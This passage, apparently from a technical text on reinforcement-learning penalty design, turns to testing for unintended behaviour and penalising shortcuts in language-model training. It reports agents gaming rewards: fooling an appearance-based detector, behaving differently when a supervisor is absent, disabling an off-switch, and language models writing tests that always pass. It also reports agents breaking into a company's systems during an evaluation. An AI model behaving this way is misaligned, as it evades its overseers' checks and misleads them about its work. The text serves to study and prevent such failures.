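But, as in the corridor, a step cost also favours anything that ends the episode early. Suppose a temptation gives 5 and ends the episode after two steps. Without penalties, it is worth 4 more than trying for the goal. A step cost of 0.1 raises that difference to 13, because most attempts at the goal run for the full 100 steps.

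Large step penalties can also slow learning. Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to slide an object to a target. The arm received −1 at every step until it succeeded, plus an extra penalty at random steps. An extra −5 worked best when applied on about half of the steps, and an extra −10 worked best on 30%. The average total penalty was similar at these two settings, about 3.5 and 4 per step, and success declined when it was larger. Because the timing was random, the arm could not avoid the extra penalty by changing its behaviour. The researchers used only one random seed for training, so the exact peak may not be reliable.

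A designer can also penalize inaction. In a competition to control a simulated person with a prosthetic leg, one team's agents settled for standing still. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes how the team multiplied the penalty for moving at the wrong speed by eight and capped it at 12, which made the reward for standing still slightly negative. Moving at the right speed still earned 10.

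*RoboHarness-RL* (2026) applies this idea to a vision-language model that controls a robot through software tools. When the model checks whether a task is complete and finds that it isn't, it can stall by calling tools that only read information. The reward for an episode is

r = success − 0.5 × min(e, 160)/160,

where success is 1 or 0 and e is the number of stalling calls, after an allowance of four in each run of them. This type of training compares several attempts at the same task, so if they all fail with a reward of 0, the model has nothing to learn from. With the stalling penalty, a failed attempt that kept acting scores higher than one that stalled. The penalty never exceeds half the reward for success, so every successful attempt still ranks above every failure.

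### Optimistic starting values

An agent that starts with high estimates will try an action several times before giving it up. In the example with p = 0.2, suppose the estimate for trying starts at 10 instead of 0. After n failures in a row, it is

−0.6 + 10.6 × 0.9ⁿ.

It takes 28 failures to bring this estimate below zero. With a success rate of one in ten, the chance of at least one success in 28 attempts is about 95%, compared with 10% for an agent that gives up after one failure. If the first success comes when the estimate is near zero, the estimate rises to about 0.9, and nine more failures would bring it below zero again. So the agent also has to become more skilled during this time, or it may give up later.

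In a small environment, the designer can set the starting estimates directly. This is harder with a neural network, whose untrained estimates are usually close to zero. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, shift the rewards instead. If an agent receives an extra reward b at every step for ever, all true values change by b/(1 − γ). With b = −0.5 and γ = 0.95, they fall by 10, so starting the estimates at zero has the same effect as starting them at 10 under the original rewards.

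Sun and colleagues first tested a negative reward shift in a maze with a reward only at the far corner. Q-learning with the shift learned faster than Q-learning with random exploration or a bonus for rarely visited states. They then tested DQN on Mountain Car and four grid navigation tasks, with ten runs each, and a shift of −0.5 improved exploration.

Sun and colleagues also added RND, a bonus for states that a neural network has not yet learned to recognise. The usual positive bonus made DQN perform worse than no bonus. At the start of training every state is new, so RND adds roughly the same positive reward everywhere, which makes untried actions look worse than they are. Also, an agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimate has to visit a new state before it can learn that the state carries a bonus. RND helped when they subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never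 positive. Positive bonuses worked in MysteryPath probably because PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions instead of always choosing the one with the highest estimate.

The theory assumes that every policy receives the shift for the same number of steps. In a task where episodes can end, a shift of −0.5 is a penalty on each step, and it can change which policy is best. Even much smaller step penalties did so in the corridor.

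A constant potential avoids this problem. If γ = 0.95 and every square except the two ends has a potential of 10, each step before the last receives −0.5 and the last step receives −10, whichever end the agent reaches. This lowers the returns for going left and for reaching the goal by 10 each, so their order stays the same. The constant comes from Müller and Kudenko's method, but has the opposite sign to the one that cancelled a step cost.

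Sun and colleagues note that they have no theory for choosing the size of the shift. For simulated robots, they trained three value networks with shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on the same experience and picked one at random for each policy update. This outperformed the standard algorithm, TD3, in all five tasks.

### When no fixed penalty works

The upper limit of 0.33 becomes a serious problem once there is a temptation to deter. Suppose a tempting behaviour gives 5, and the detector also fires on harmless moves, so each attempt at the goal still incurs three penalties. An attempt is worth 1 before penalties, so even if attempts incurred none, the penalty on the temptation would have to exceed 4 for the agent to prefer the attempt. But the penalty has to stay below 0.33 for an attempt to be better than waiting, so no fixed penalty meets both conditions. In this example, a larger penalty also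 increases the temptation's advantage over trying, because the agent incurs the penalty three times when it tries and only once when it gives in.

More generally, let q be the chance of success and m the average number of penalties per attempt. If the agent incurs one penalty for the tempting behaviour, the two conditions are

p < 10q/m and p(1 − m) > 5 − 10q.

When q is below 0.5, a penalty can satisfy both only if m is less than 2q. The table shows which penalties work at two levels of skill.

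| Penalties per attempt | Success rate 0.1 | Success rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 4 | above 2 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 to 10 | 2.2 to 30 |
| 0.2 | none | 2.5 to 15 |
| 0.5 | none | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | none | none |

At a success rate of 0.1, a wide range of penalties can work if the detector raises a false alarm once in ten attempts, but none can if it does so once in five. If small penalties fail to deter the tempting behaviour and large ones stop the agent from trying, the designer should count the false alarms before testing more penalty sizes.

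A narrower detector is usually the best remedy, because it stops penalising useful attempts without weakening the penalty for giving in to the temptation. In the corridor, the detector should fire when the agent collects the left-hand reward, not whenever it steps left. But if the agent actually commits the penalised behaviour by accident, better detection won't help, and the designer has to change the timing of the penalty or improve the agent's skill.

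The designer should also check that the agent carries out the actions it chooses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions with safe ones, may turn many different chosen actions into the same one, so the agent appears to explore when it doesn't. The book recommends recording the difference between chosen and executed actions. It also advises that, before changing the algorithm, the designer check whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward and whether a scripted expert can solve the task.

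### Penalties that grow with skill

Researchers who train walking robots often begin with weak penalties and strengthen them later. They penalise wasted energy, jerky movements and similar faults, all of which a robot can avoid by standing still. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the reward is

r_total = r_vel − k × r_pen,

where r_vel rewards the robot for moving at the commanded speed, r_pen is the sum of the penalties, and k rises slowly from 0 to 1 during training. The robot first learns to follow the command in any way it can, and then learns to do so smoothly. An earlier paper, *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), starts k above zero and advises choosing a starting value that prevents the early tendency to stand still.

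Some schedules depend only on time. *RMA* (2021) starts k at 0.03 and raises it to the power 0.997 after every training iteration. k reaches half its final value after about 540 iterations and nine tenths after about 1,170, whether or not the robot can walk by then.

*GeCCo* (2025) ties the penalties to performance instead. Its robot has to place its feet on a series of targets. The difficulty goes up a level when the robot completes at least ten stages in an episode and down when it completes fewer than five. The penalties for wrong contacts start at zero and increase with the level. This is safer because the agent's skill limits how large the penalties can get, and a robot that starts to fail gets weaker penalties again.

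Other researchers split training into two stages. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), the agent first trains on the task reward alone, then training switches automatically to the full reward, which includes the constraints. Agents that trained on the full reward from the start sometimes learned only to satisfy the constraints. The two-stage method helped more when the constraints were weighted more heavily. The main benefit came from keeping the network already trained on the task rather than from reusing the experience it had collected. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) found the method most useful when the agent could learn the task but the extra reward terms conflicted with the exploration it needed.

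Schedules suit these robots because their tasks offer no competing reward. If a temptation gives a reward of 5 and its penalty starts at zero, the agent will learn the tempting behaviour before the penalty is large enough to deter it. By the break-even formula, agents with little skill also need the largest penalty on a temptation. A designer can keep that penalty at full size from the start and use a schedule only for penalties the agent incurs by accident, but this requires a detector that can distinguish accidents from the tempting behaviour.

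### Demonstrations and easier starts

Designers can use larger penalties as an agent becomes more skilled. If reaching the goal earns 10 and each attempt incurs three penalties, raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the upper limit on each penalty from 0.33 to 1.67. At a success rate of 0.5, the expected reward from an attempt, before penalties, also equals a temptation's reward of 5.

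One way to raise the success rate is to make the early tasks easier. In *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022), a robot that has to climb stairs first trains on flat floors for 3,000 iterations. The step height then increases to 10 centimetres over the next 8,000 iterations. Without easier tasks at the start, an agent may learn to stand in place to avoid falling.

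Demonstrations can provide the first successes directly, and the Go-Explore algorithm creates its own. It returns to places it has already reached and explores from there, so losing a few points on the way doesn't stop it from exploring further. It then trains an agent to imitate its best runs in a less predictable version of the game. On Pitfall!, it scored 59,494 on average. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that the method beat human performance on every Atari game where earlier algorithms had failed to under the usual rules.

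Demonstrations don't need a new reward or penalty, so they create no new temptation. But someone has to be able to perform the task, or a program has to be able to search for a solution. Go-Explore also depends on returning reliably to earlier states, which is much easier in a simulator than in the physical world.

### Side effects of exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus needs no demonstrations and, in MysteryPath, it undid the penalty's damage. However, it also rewards the agent for something other than the goal. In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent keeps watching a source of random images because they are always new. In "dancing with skulls", an agent stays close to hazards because the situation is rare. Penalties can encourage this, since the agent visits penalised states less often, so the bonus for them stays high.

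Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, measured such changes in five grid tasks, with ten runs for each method. They included tasks that agents could learn without a bonus, to provide normal behaviour for comparison. They tested separate bonuses for rarely visited states, random behaviour and situations the agent could not predict.

On a small map with a locked door, all three bonuses helped agents reach the maximum reward earlier. On a much larger version, only agents with the bonus for rare states learned the task, and they did so in four of ten runs. On a map of four connected rooms, all three bonuses lowered the average reward without noticeably improving coverage of the map. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the bonuses distracted the agents from the goal.

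They also compared where the trained agents spent their time, using a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap. Agents with a bonus scored between 0.27 and 0.99 when compared with an agent without one. Some of this difference would occur between any two training runs, so the scores don't measure the bonus's effect alone.

The researchers then combined each bonus with GRM, a method that guarantees the bonus does not change which policy is best. With the bonus for rare states, GRM raised the number of successful runs on the large map from four to six. But on a map with two coloured doors, agents with that bonus learned in all ten runs without GRM and in only seven with it. As with potential-based shaping, preserving the best policy does not ensure that the agent will learn it.

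The size of a bonus can be as hard to choose as the size of a penalty. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned the bonus multiplier separately for each map and chose values from 0.000001 to 1. Malegaonkar and colleagues used 0.03 for all their main results. When they tried 0.1 on the two networks that had gained most from E3B, both had a success rate of zero after five million steps, though they ran each network only once.

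A bonus can also interfere with a reward that already guides the agent well. In another version of MysteryPath, Malegaonkar and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. The networks with memory succeeded 49% of the time on average without a bonus and 39% with E3B. NovelD, which gives smaller and less frequent rewards, raised the average to 51%.

Designers can limit these side effects by removing the bonus once the agent has found the goal. Devidze's bonus shrinks as the agent revisits a state, while *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a walking robot whose exploration reward disappears after a few training iterations. The robot's task reward came only at the end of the episode, however, so it learned to wait and then run to the target at the last moment. The researchers added a small penalty for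 waiting while far from the target.

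## Testing for behaviour the penalty did not intend

The robot that learned to wait and then run was given a new penalty for waiting. Such a fix can lead an agent to another unwanted behaviour, and a designer can't tell whether it has from the number of penalised events alone. That number falls when the agent starts pursuing the goal, but also when it finds a variant that the detector misses, ends the episode early, avoids useful places near the penalised one, interferes with its surroundings to prevent the event, or stops exploring. These failures have different mechanisms, so each needs its own test.

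### Variants that the detector misses

If the detector catches each instance of the tempting behaviour with probability t, whatever form the behaviour takes, the agent loses tp on average instead of p, so the designer has to divide the break-even penalty by t. In the corridor, a competent agent needs a penalty of 1.03 to give up the one-off reward of 5. If the detector catches half the instances, the penalty must be 2.06, and if it catches one in ten, 10.3. Halving t doubles the penalty required, and with it the agent's loss from each false alarm, so a designer who makes up for a weak detector with a larger penalty may discourage attempts at the goal.

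The calculation fails if the detector always misses some variant. Suppose the agent can also collect the reward of 5 by a three-step route that the detector doesn't recognise. That route is worth 0.95³ × 5 = 4.29, compared with 3.59 for the goal. Any penalty above 0.25 on the usual two-step route makes the agent switch to the three-step one, and raising the penalty further never makes it choose the goal. The goal is the better choice only if the undetected route takes at least seven steps.

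The detection rate can also change during training. If an untrained agent uses the two routes equally often, the designer will measure t = 0.5 and set a penalty of just over 2.06. Training then favours the route with no penalty, and t falls to zero, so the designer should measure t again on the trained agent.

This failure shows up when penalised events become rare but the agent reaches the goal no more often than before. To test for it, the designer can watch a random sample of the episodes that the detector passed. Suppose the detector flagged 40 episodes and passed 1,000, and the designer finds the behaviour in 6 of 100 sampled episodes. The detector has missed about 60 cases and caught 40, so t is about 0.4. If the six cases look alike, widening the detector will help more than raising the penalty.

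Knox and colleagues suggest a further check. The designer takes a recorded episode that contains the unwanted behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove it, and compares the two returns. If the original still has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

#### Changing what the detector receives

A detector that measures appearances is especially easy to get around. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is trained to minimise visible clutter and so might hide things in the wrong cabinets or under tables.

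*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar failure in a small simulated garden. Each task in the paper has a training reward and a separate performance score, which the agent never receives. In the garden, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. If it steps onto a square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and all the plants look watered. The researchers trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN), for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. A penalty for dry plants would not have helped if its detector had relied on the same observations.

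#### Behaving differently when watched

In another of their tasks, taking a shortcut to the goal incurs a penalty of 30, but only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can observe whether it is there. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

The penalty averages 0.5 × 30 = 15 over all episodes. Each step reduces the reward by 1, so this average penalty would deter any short cut that saved fewer than 15 steps if the agent could not tell whether the supervisor was there. Because the agent can tell, it faces a penalty of 30 when the supervisor is there and none otherwise. The formula tp holds only when nothing the agent observes predicts detection.

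To test whether an agent behaves differently when it is supervised, the designer can run it from the same starting states and change only the cue that shows whether a supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues suggested randomised inspections as a remedy but did not try them. With language models, the designer must also consider whether a penalty teaches the model to conceal the penalised behaviour.

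### Ending the episode to avoid further costs

Suppose every step costs 0.2, an episode lasts 100 steps, and an agent that tries for the goal has a one-in-five chance of earning 10 at the end. Without discounting, trying returns

0.2 × 10 − 100 × 0.2 = −18.

If a crash ends the episode immediately with a penalty of 5, crashing returns −5 and is the better choice. More skill wouldn't change this, because even an agent that always succeeded would return 10 − 20 = −10. The designer has to raise the crash penalty above 18 or reduce the step penalty. If the crash penalty stays at 5, the step penalty must be below 0.07 for the current agent and below 0.15 for one that always succeeds.

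The agents in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' experiment had learned to walk into lava. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes another case, in which a controller has to balance a pendulum upright. The controller received penalties as it moved, and the simulation ended if the pendulum left the permitted region. The controller could therefore stop the penalties by driving the pendulum out of the region. This created a false optimum, a solution that scored better than its neighbours. The false optimum disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalties with rewards, or added an "alive bonus", a fixed reward for every step before the episode ends.

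An alive bonus can be too large. In the example above, a bonus of more than 0.13 a step makes trying better than crashing. But if the agent later learns to reach the goal in 20 steps, success ends the episode and forfeits 80 bonuses. With a bonus above 0.325 a step, the agent would then earn more by staying alive for all 100 steps without reaching the goal.

The sign of early termination is that episodes become shorter and the return rises, but the success rate does not rise. The designer should record why each episode ended, because a shorter episode can also mean that the agent is reaching the goal faster.

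Unintended behaviour sometimes comes from a fault in the program. Many implementations of imitation learning, which trains agents from demonstrations, wrongly assign a value of zero to states that end the episode. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test for this with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so the agent should keep the episode going, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should end it. A designer needs to run both versions, because a biased algorithm does well in one and badly in the other.

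#### When ending the episode is itself a penalty

Designers often end an episode as soon as the agent does something forbidden, so the agent loses everything it could still have earned. In the corridor with a detour, a competent agent that has collected the left-hand reward can still go on to the goal, which is 22 steps away and worth 3.24 from that square. If the episode ends at the left-hand square, the agent loses that 3.24, which is far more than the break-even penalty of 0.26 for a detour reward of 1.

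This hidden penalty appeared in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), which adjusts an already trained policy using an expert's emergency stops. The researchers ended the episode at each stop but set the added reward to zero throughout. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. To correct this, they still ended the episode at each stop but had the learning algorithm count the estimated value of the next state, as if the task had continued. A designer can run the same control by setting p to zero and keeping the rule that ends the episode. If the agent still avoids the behaviour, the rule is acting as a penalty.

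### Staying too far from the penalised behaviour

An agent may avoid useful states because they are close to penalised ones. Suppose the direct route to the corridor's goal begins beside a square with penalty p, and the agent slips onto that square in 5% of passes. Each pass then lowers the agent's return by 0.05p on average. A safer route that takes four extra steps lowers the goal's value from 3.59 to 2.92, so the agent should prefer the safer route when p is above about 13. If there is no safer route, the agent should give up the goal when p is above about 72.

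Both choices are correct under the training reward, although the designer may want neither. They happen at penalties well above the 1.03 needed to deter the temptation, which is a reason not to add a large safety margin.

Overlapping penalties can have the same effect. Knox and colleagues describe a car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both include damage to the car, so the agent is penalised for it twice. They recommend separating damage to the car from harm to people and other objects, and counting that damage only once.

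To detect over-avoidance, the designer can map how often the agent visits each state at several penalty sizes. If a larger penalty keeps reducing visits to the surrounding states after the tempting behaviour has disappeared, the extra penalty is only adding over-avoidance. A more direct test is to put a goal next to the penalised state and see whether the agent still collects it.

### Interfering with the surroundings

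Some detectors trigger a penalty for an event regardless of who caused it. Suppose a robot loses 10 points of reward whenever a vase breaks, and a cat breaks one in 50% of episodes. The robot can then raise its expected reward by up to 5 points per episode by shutting the cat out, and doubling the penalty doubles that incentive.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues define interference as departing from a default course of action, such as doing nothing, for any purpose other than the task. Under this definition, a designer can test for an incentive to interfere by setting the task's reward to zero and leaving the other terms in place. The agent has that incentive if any policy then has a higher return than doing nothing. In SafeLife, this test could have exposed the agents' incentive to destroy newly generated cells.

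Krakovna and colleagues studied an extra reward for keeping future goals within reach, to avoid listing every side effect by hand. A goal that is N steps from the agent's current state has a value of γᴺ, and a goal the agent can no longer reach has a value of zero. The extra reward is proportional to the average of these values over all possible goals. Breaking a vase lowers the reward because goals that involve an intact vase become unreachable.

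In one test task, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent was rewarded for keeping future goals reachable, including goals that involve the dish, so it took a longer route to remove the dish from the belt. To prevent this, the revised reward compares the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. If the agent would need N steps to reach a goal and the imaginary agent would need N′, the goal counts for γ^max(N, N′). When the dish would have been eaten anyway, N′ is infinite, so the agent earns nothing for saving it.

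The experiments also included a reversibility reward, which depends only on whether the agent can return to its starting state. The table shows the average number of interference events or side effects per episode. The "exact" versions store a separate value for each state, while the "network" versions use a neural network.

| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Two boxes and coins: side effects | Three boxes and coins: side effects |
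|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future goals, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future goals compared with inaction, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future goals, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future goals compared with inaction, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Comparing with inaction removed almost all the interference. The network versions still caused about one side effect per episode in the largest puzzle, where the exact versions ran out of memory.

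Reversibility failed in the box and coin puzzles because the agent couldn't both finish the task and return to the starting state. It lost the extra reward whatever it did, so it took the fastest route and pushed boxes where it couldn't retrieve them. A penalty that the agent incurs only once, however much damage it does, has the same flaw. If the task makes some damage unavoidable, the penalty must increase with each further instance to discourage more.

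A penalty's effect also depends on the moment from which it measures inaction. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door on its way to a shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. Suppose the penalty compares the predicted effects of each action with those of doing nothing from the previous step onwards. The agent is then penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing would let the vase break, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the penalty instead uses inaction from the start of the episode, the agent has a reason to close the door.

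Leike and colleagues point out a weakness of comparing with inaction. If doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, an agent might avoid achieving its objective, or achieve it and then restore the bad outcome. A designer who uses this comparison therefore has to check that the outcome of doing nothing is acceptable.

An agent can also interfere with the designer's controls. In Leike and colleagues' off-switch task, the route to the goal crosses a square that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable this mechanism by detouring to press a button. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, as theory predicts for algorithms of its kind.

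### Tuning the reward by trial and error

When an agent fails one of these tests, the designer usually changes the penalty and trains again. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their driving rewards by repeated adjustment. A reward tuned this way may work with one learning algorithm but fail with another.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the earlier examples of experts writing rewards for an agent that moves between food and water. The agent becomes hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

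Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions, usually ten times for each setting, and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each result moves an estimate) and ranked the functions again. They compared algorithms the same way, using 107 functions that experts had written. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, −1 means they have the reverse order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

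| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that two settings agree on which of two reward functions is better only about 54% of the time. Random variation between training runs probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Changing the discount factor can also alter which policy is best, as it does in the corridor. But changing the learning rate disturbed the ranking just as much, even though it cannot alter which policy is best.

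One reward function gave 0.1 at each step when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 at every other step. In 1,000 further runs, agents avoided hunger on about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 6 with a discount factor of 0.99, averaged over training.

The most extreme difference between algorithms shrank when the researchers repeated the experiment. In the first runs with one expert's reward function, DDQN agents avoided hunger on about 46 steps per episode and A2C agents on almost none. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 28 and 3. The difference was still large, but choosing the most extreme of many results had exaggerated it. The best result in a sweep of penalties will probably be exaggerated for the same reason, so a designer should test that penalty again with new seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a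 training run.

In the user study, 30 experts had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. 97% of them added guidance to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the score itself. Of the experts, 22 tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in an easy layout. Fifteen of those 22 had rejected another reward function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Each expert had several chances to meet this criterion, so some of the 15 cases may be due to luck. The study also covers only one small task.

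The corridor shows how a tuned penalty can fail in this way. A penalty of 1.5 deters a competent agent from taking the reward of 5 when γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.90 the break-even penalty is 3.50, so an agent trained with a penalty of 1.5 would take the reward.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and another that the designer can tune to help the agent learn. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for the learning reward, but would change the task reward only if watching the agent had changed the designer's understanding of what the task should reward.

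### A sequence of tests

The easiest test is to log each reward term separately. In the crashing example, when the agent switches from trying to reach the goal to crashing, the total return rises from −18 to −5, which looks like progress. The separate terms show that the average goal reward has fallen from 2 to 0 and the step penalties have almost disappeared.

The designer should then score the agent on a measure that is not used in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats a rising reward without a matching rise in the real task metric as a sign of reward hacking. Leike and colleagues' boat race, a grid version of CoastRunners, rewards the agent for entering marked squares in the right direction but scores it on its progress around the track. Both algorithms tested there earned high rewards by moving back and forth on the spot, which was clear from their progress scores. If the designer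 also uses the measure to choose between penalties, that measure becomes part of the tuning, so the final check needs a different measure or new levels.

Comparing the agent with inaction requires no training either. The designer scripts one policy that does nothing and another that ends the episode as soon as possible, then calculates both returns. In the crashing example, doing nothing for 100 steps returns −20, trying returns −18 and crashing returns −5. Trying beats doing nothing, so a comparison with inaction alone would have made the reward look sound. The designer should also score the scripted policies on the separate measure, because an agent can beat inaction on the training reward while doing more harm.

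The next test is to continue training the agent without the penalty, and also to train a new agent that never had it. Switching the penalty off without further training usually shows nothing, because the policy chooses actions from states, not rewards. If the tempting behaviour returns in the first agent, the penalty is still needed. If it appears only in the new agent, the penalty may have been needed only until the agent learned to reach the goal. If it appears in neither, something else in the training is preventing it.

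A designer can test what the agent has learned to avoid by moving the temptation. In the corridor, an agent trained with a penalty may learn only to go right. If the designer swaps the two rewards and the agent can see the change, it should go left, but an agent that had learned only to go right would walk to the penalised square.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of mistake in CoinRun, a game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game, however, agents continued to rely on the usual location of a piece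 of cheese until its position in training varied over quite a large area.

The designer should also test the agent with the penalised area moved. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a bridge over lava, then shifted the bridge by one square. Rainbow agents then averaged a return of −72.5 and A2C agents −78.5, although reaching the goal earns 50 before the penalty for each step. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into a wall until time ran out.

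Finally, the designer should repeat the whole sequence with different penalties and random seeds. A reasonable range is from half the break-even penalty to several times that penalty, with extra values wherever performance changes suddenly, as it did in SafeLife. If one training run in ten produces a bad agent, five runs will miss the problem 59% of the time, and the designer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 seeds and discarded the worst quarter to make their results less variable. Discarding these runs helps show what a successful agent learns, but a designer testing a penalty should keep the failed runs, because the penalty may have caused them.

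## Penalising shortcuts when training language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to write code, search for documents and use software tools. The reward usually comes from an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program or a score for search results. The tempting behaviour is a shortcut that satisfies the check without doing the task, such as replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

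A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy gives each possible next token a probability. An episode is one complete answer or, for an agent, a series of tool calls and their results. Usually every token in an answer receives the same reward, so discounting doesn't penalise long solutions. The shortcut is tempting because it is reliable. A small model may solve a fifth of a set of coding problems honestly, but it can pass every time by writing a program that disables the tests.

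*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how often 13 models took shortcuts in multi-step tool-use tasks, some chained together to imitate longer work. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but was trained differently afterwards, took shortcuts 0.6% of the time. Newer models have replaced all three.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, mention this as a possible case of reward hacking in which the agents wanted the test's answer key. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

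### How a penalty lowers the probability of an answer

Most of the experiments in this section use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. It gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty therefore discourages a shortcut only if it brings the shortcut's reward below the group's average.

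Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a coding problem. Two are correct, four use a shortcut and ten are wrong. Every answer earns 0.5 for its format, and those that pass the tests earn another 3. The table shows the advantages at three penalties, assuming a perfect detector.

| Penalty on the shortcut | Correct answer | Shortcut | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
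| 6 | 1.88 | −1.46 | 0.21 |

With a penalty of 3, a shortcut earns the same reward as a wrong answer. Doubling the penalty to 6 discourages the shortcut more strongly, but it also pulls the average reward below that of a wrong answer, so training reinforces wrong answers. When none of the answers solves the problem, any penalty above 3 has this effect.

A model learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, as with the robot-control model whose attempts all failed. A designer should therefore introduce the penalty while some answers still avoid the shortcut.

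Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out what a negative reward does to individual tokens. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the model chose token y with probability π_y and the answer received a negative reward, the logits change in proportion to

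−π_y(1 − π_y) for the chosen token, and
+π_v π_y for every other token v.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model receives a negative reward after choosing the first. The update changes the logits by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, so the probabilities become 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. Most of the first token's lost probability goes to the second, because it was already more likely than the third. If the second token also begins a shortcut, the penalty has mainly replaced one shortcut with another.

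Zhu and colleagues argue that GRPO's normalisation preserves the sign of the reward. This is true of their experiments, where an answer earns either +1 or −1, but not of the coding example. There, a wrong answer always earns 0.5, and its advantage can be positive or negative depending on the penalty for the shortcut.

### Negative reward and the variety of answers

In MysteryPath, a tiny penalty was enough to make agents stop looking for the goal, but Zhu and colleagues found that a language model can learn from negative rewards alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. One version learned only from wrong answers, each given a reward of −1, and another only from correct answers, each given +1.

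They measured variety by Pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a solution in 256 attempts. The table gives results for two sets of test problems.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
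| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO, with both | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with positive rewards reduced to a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

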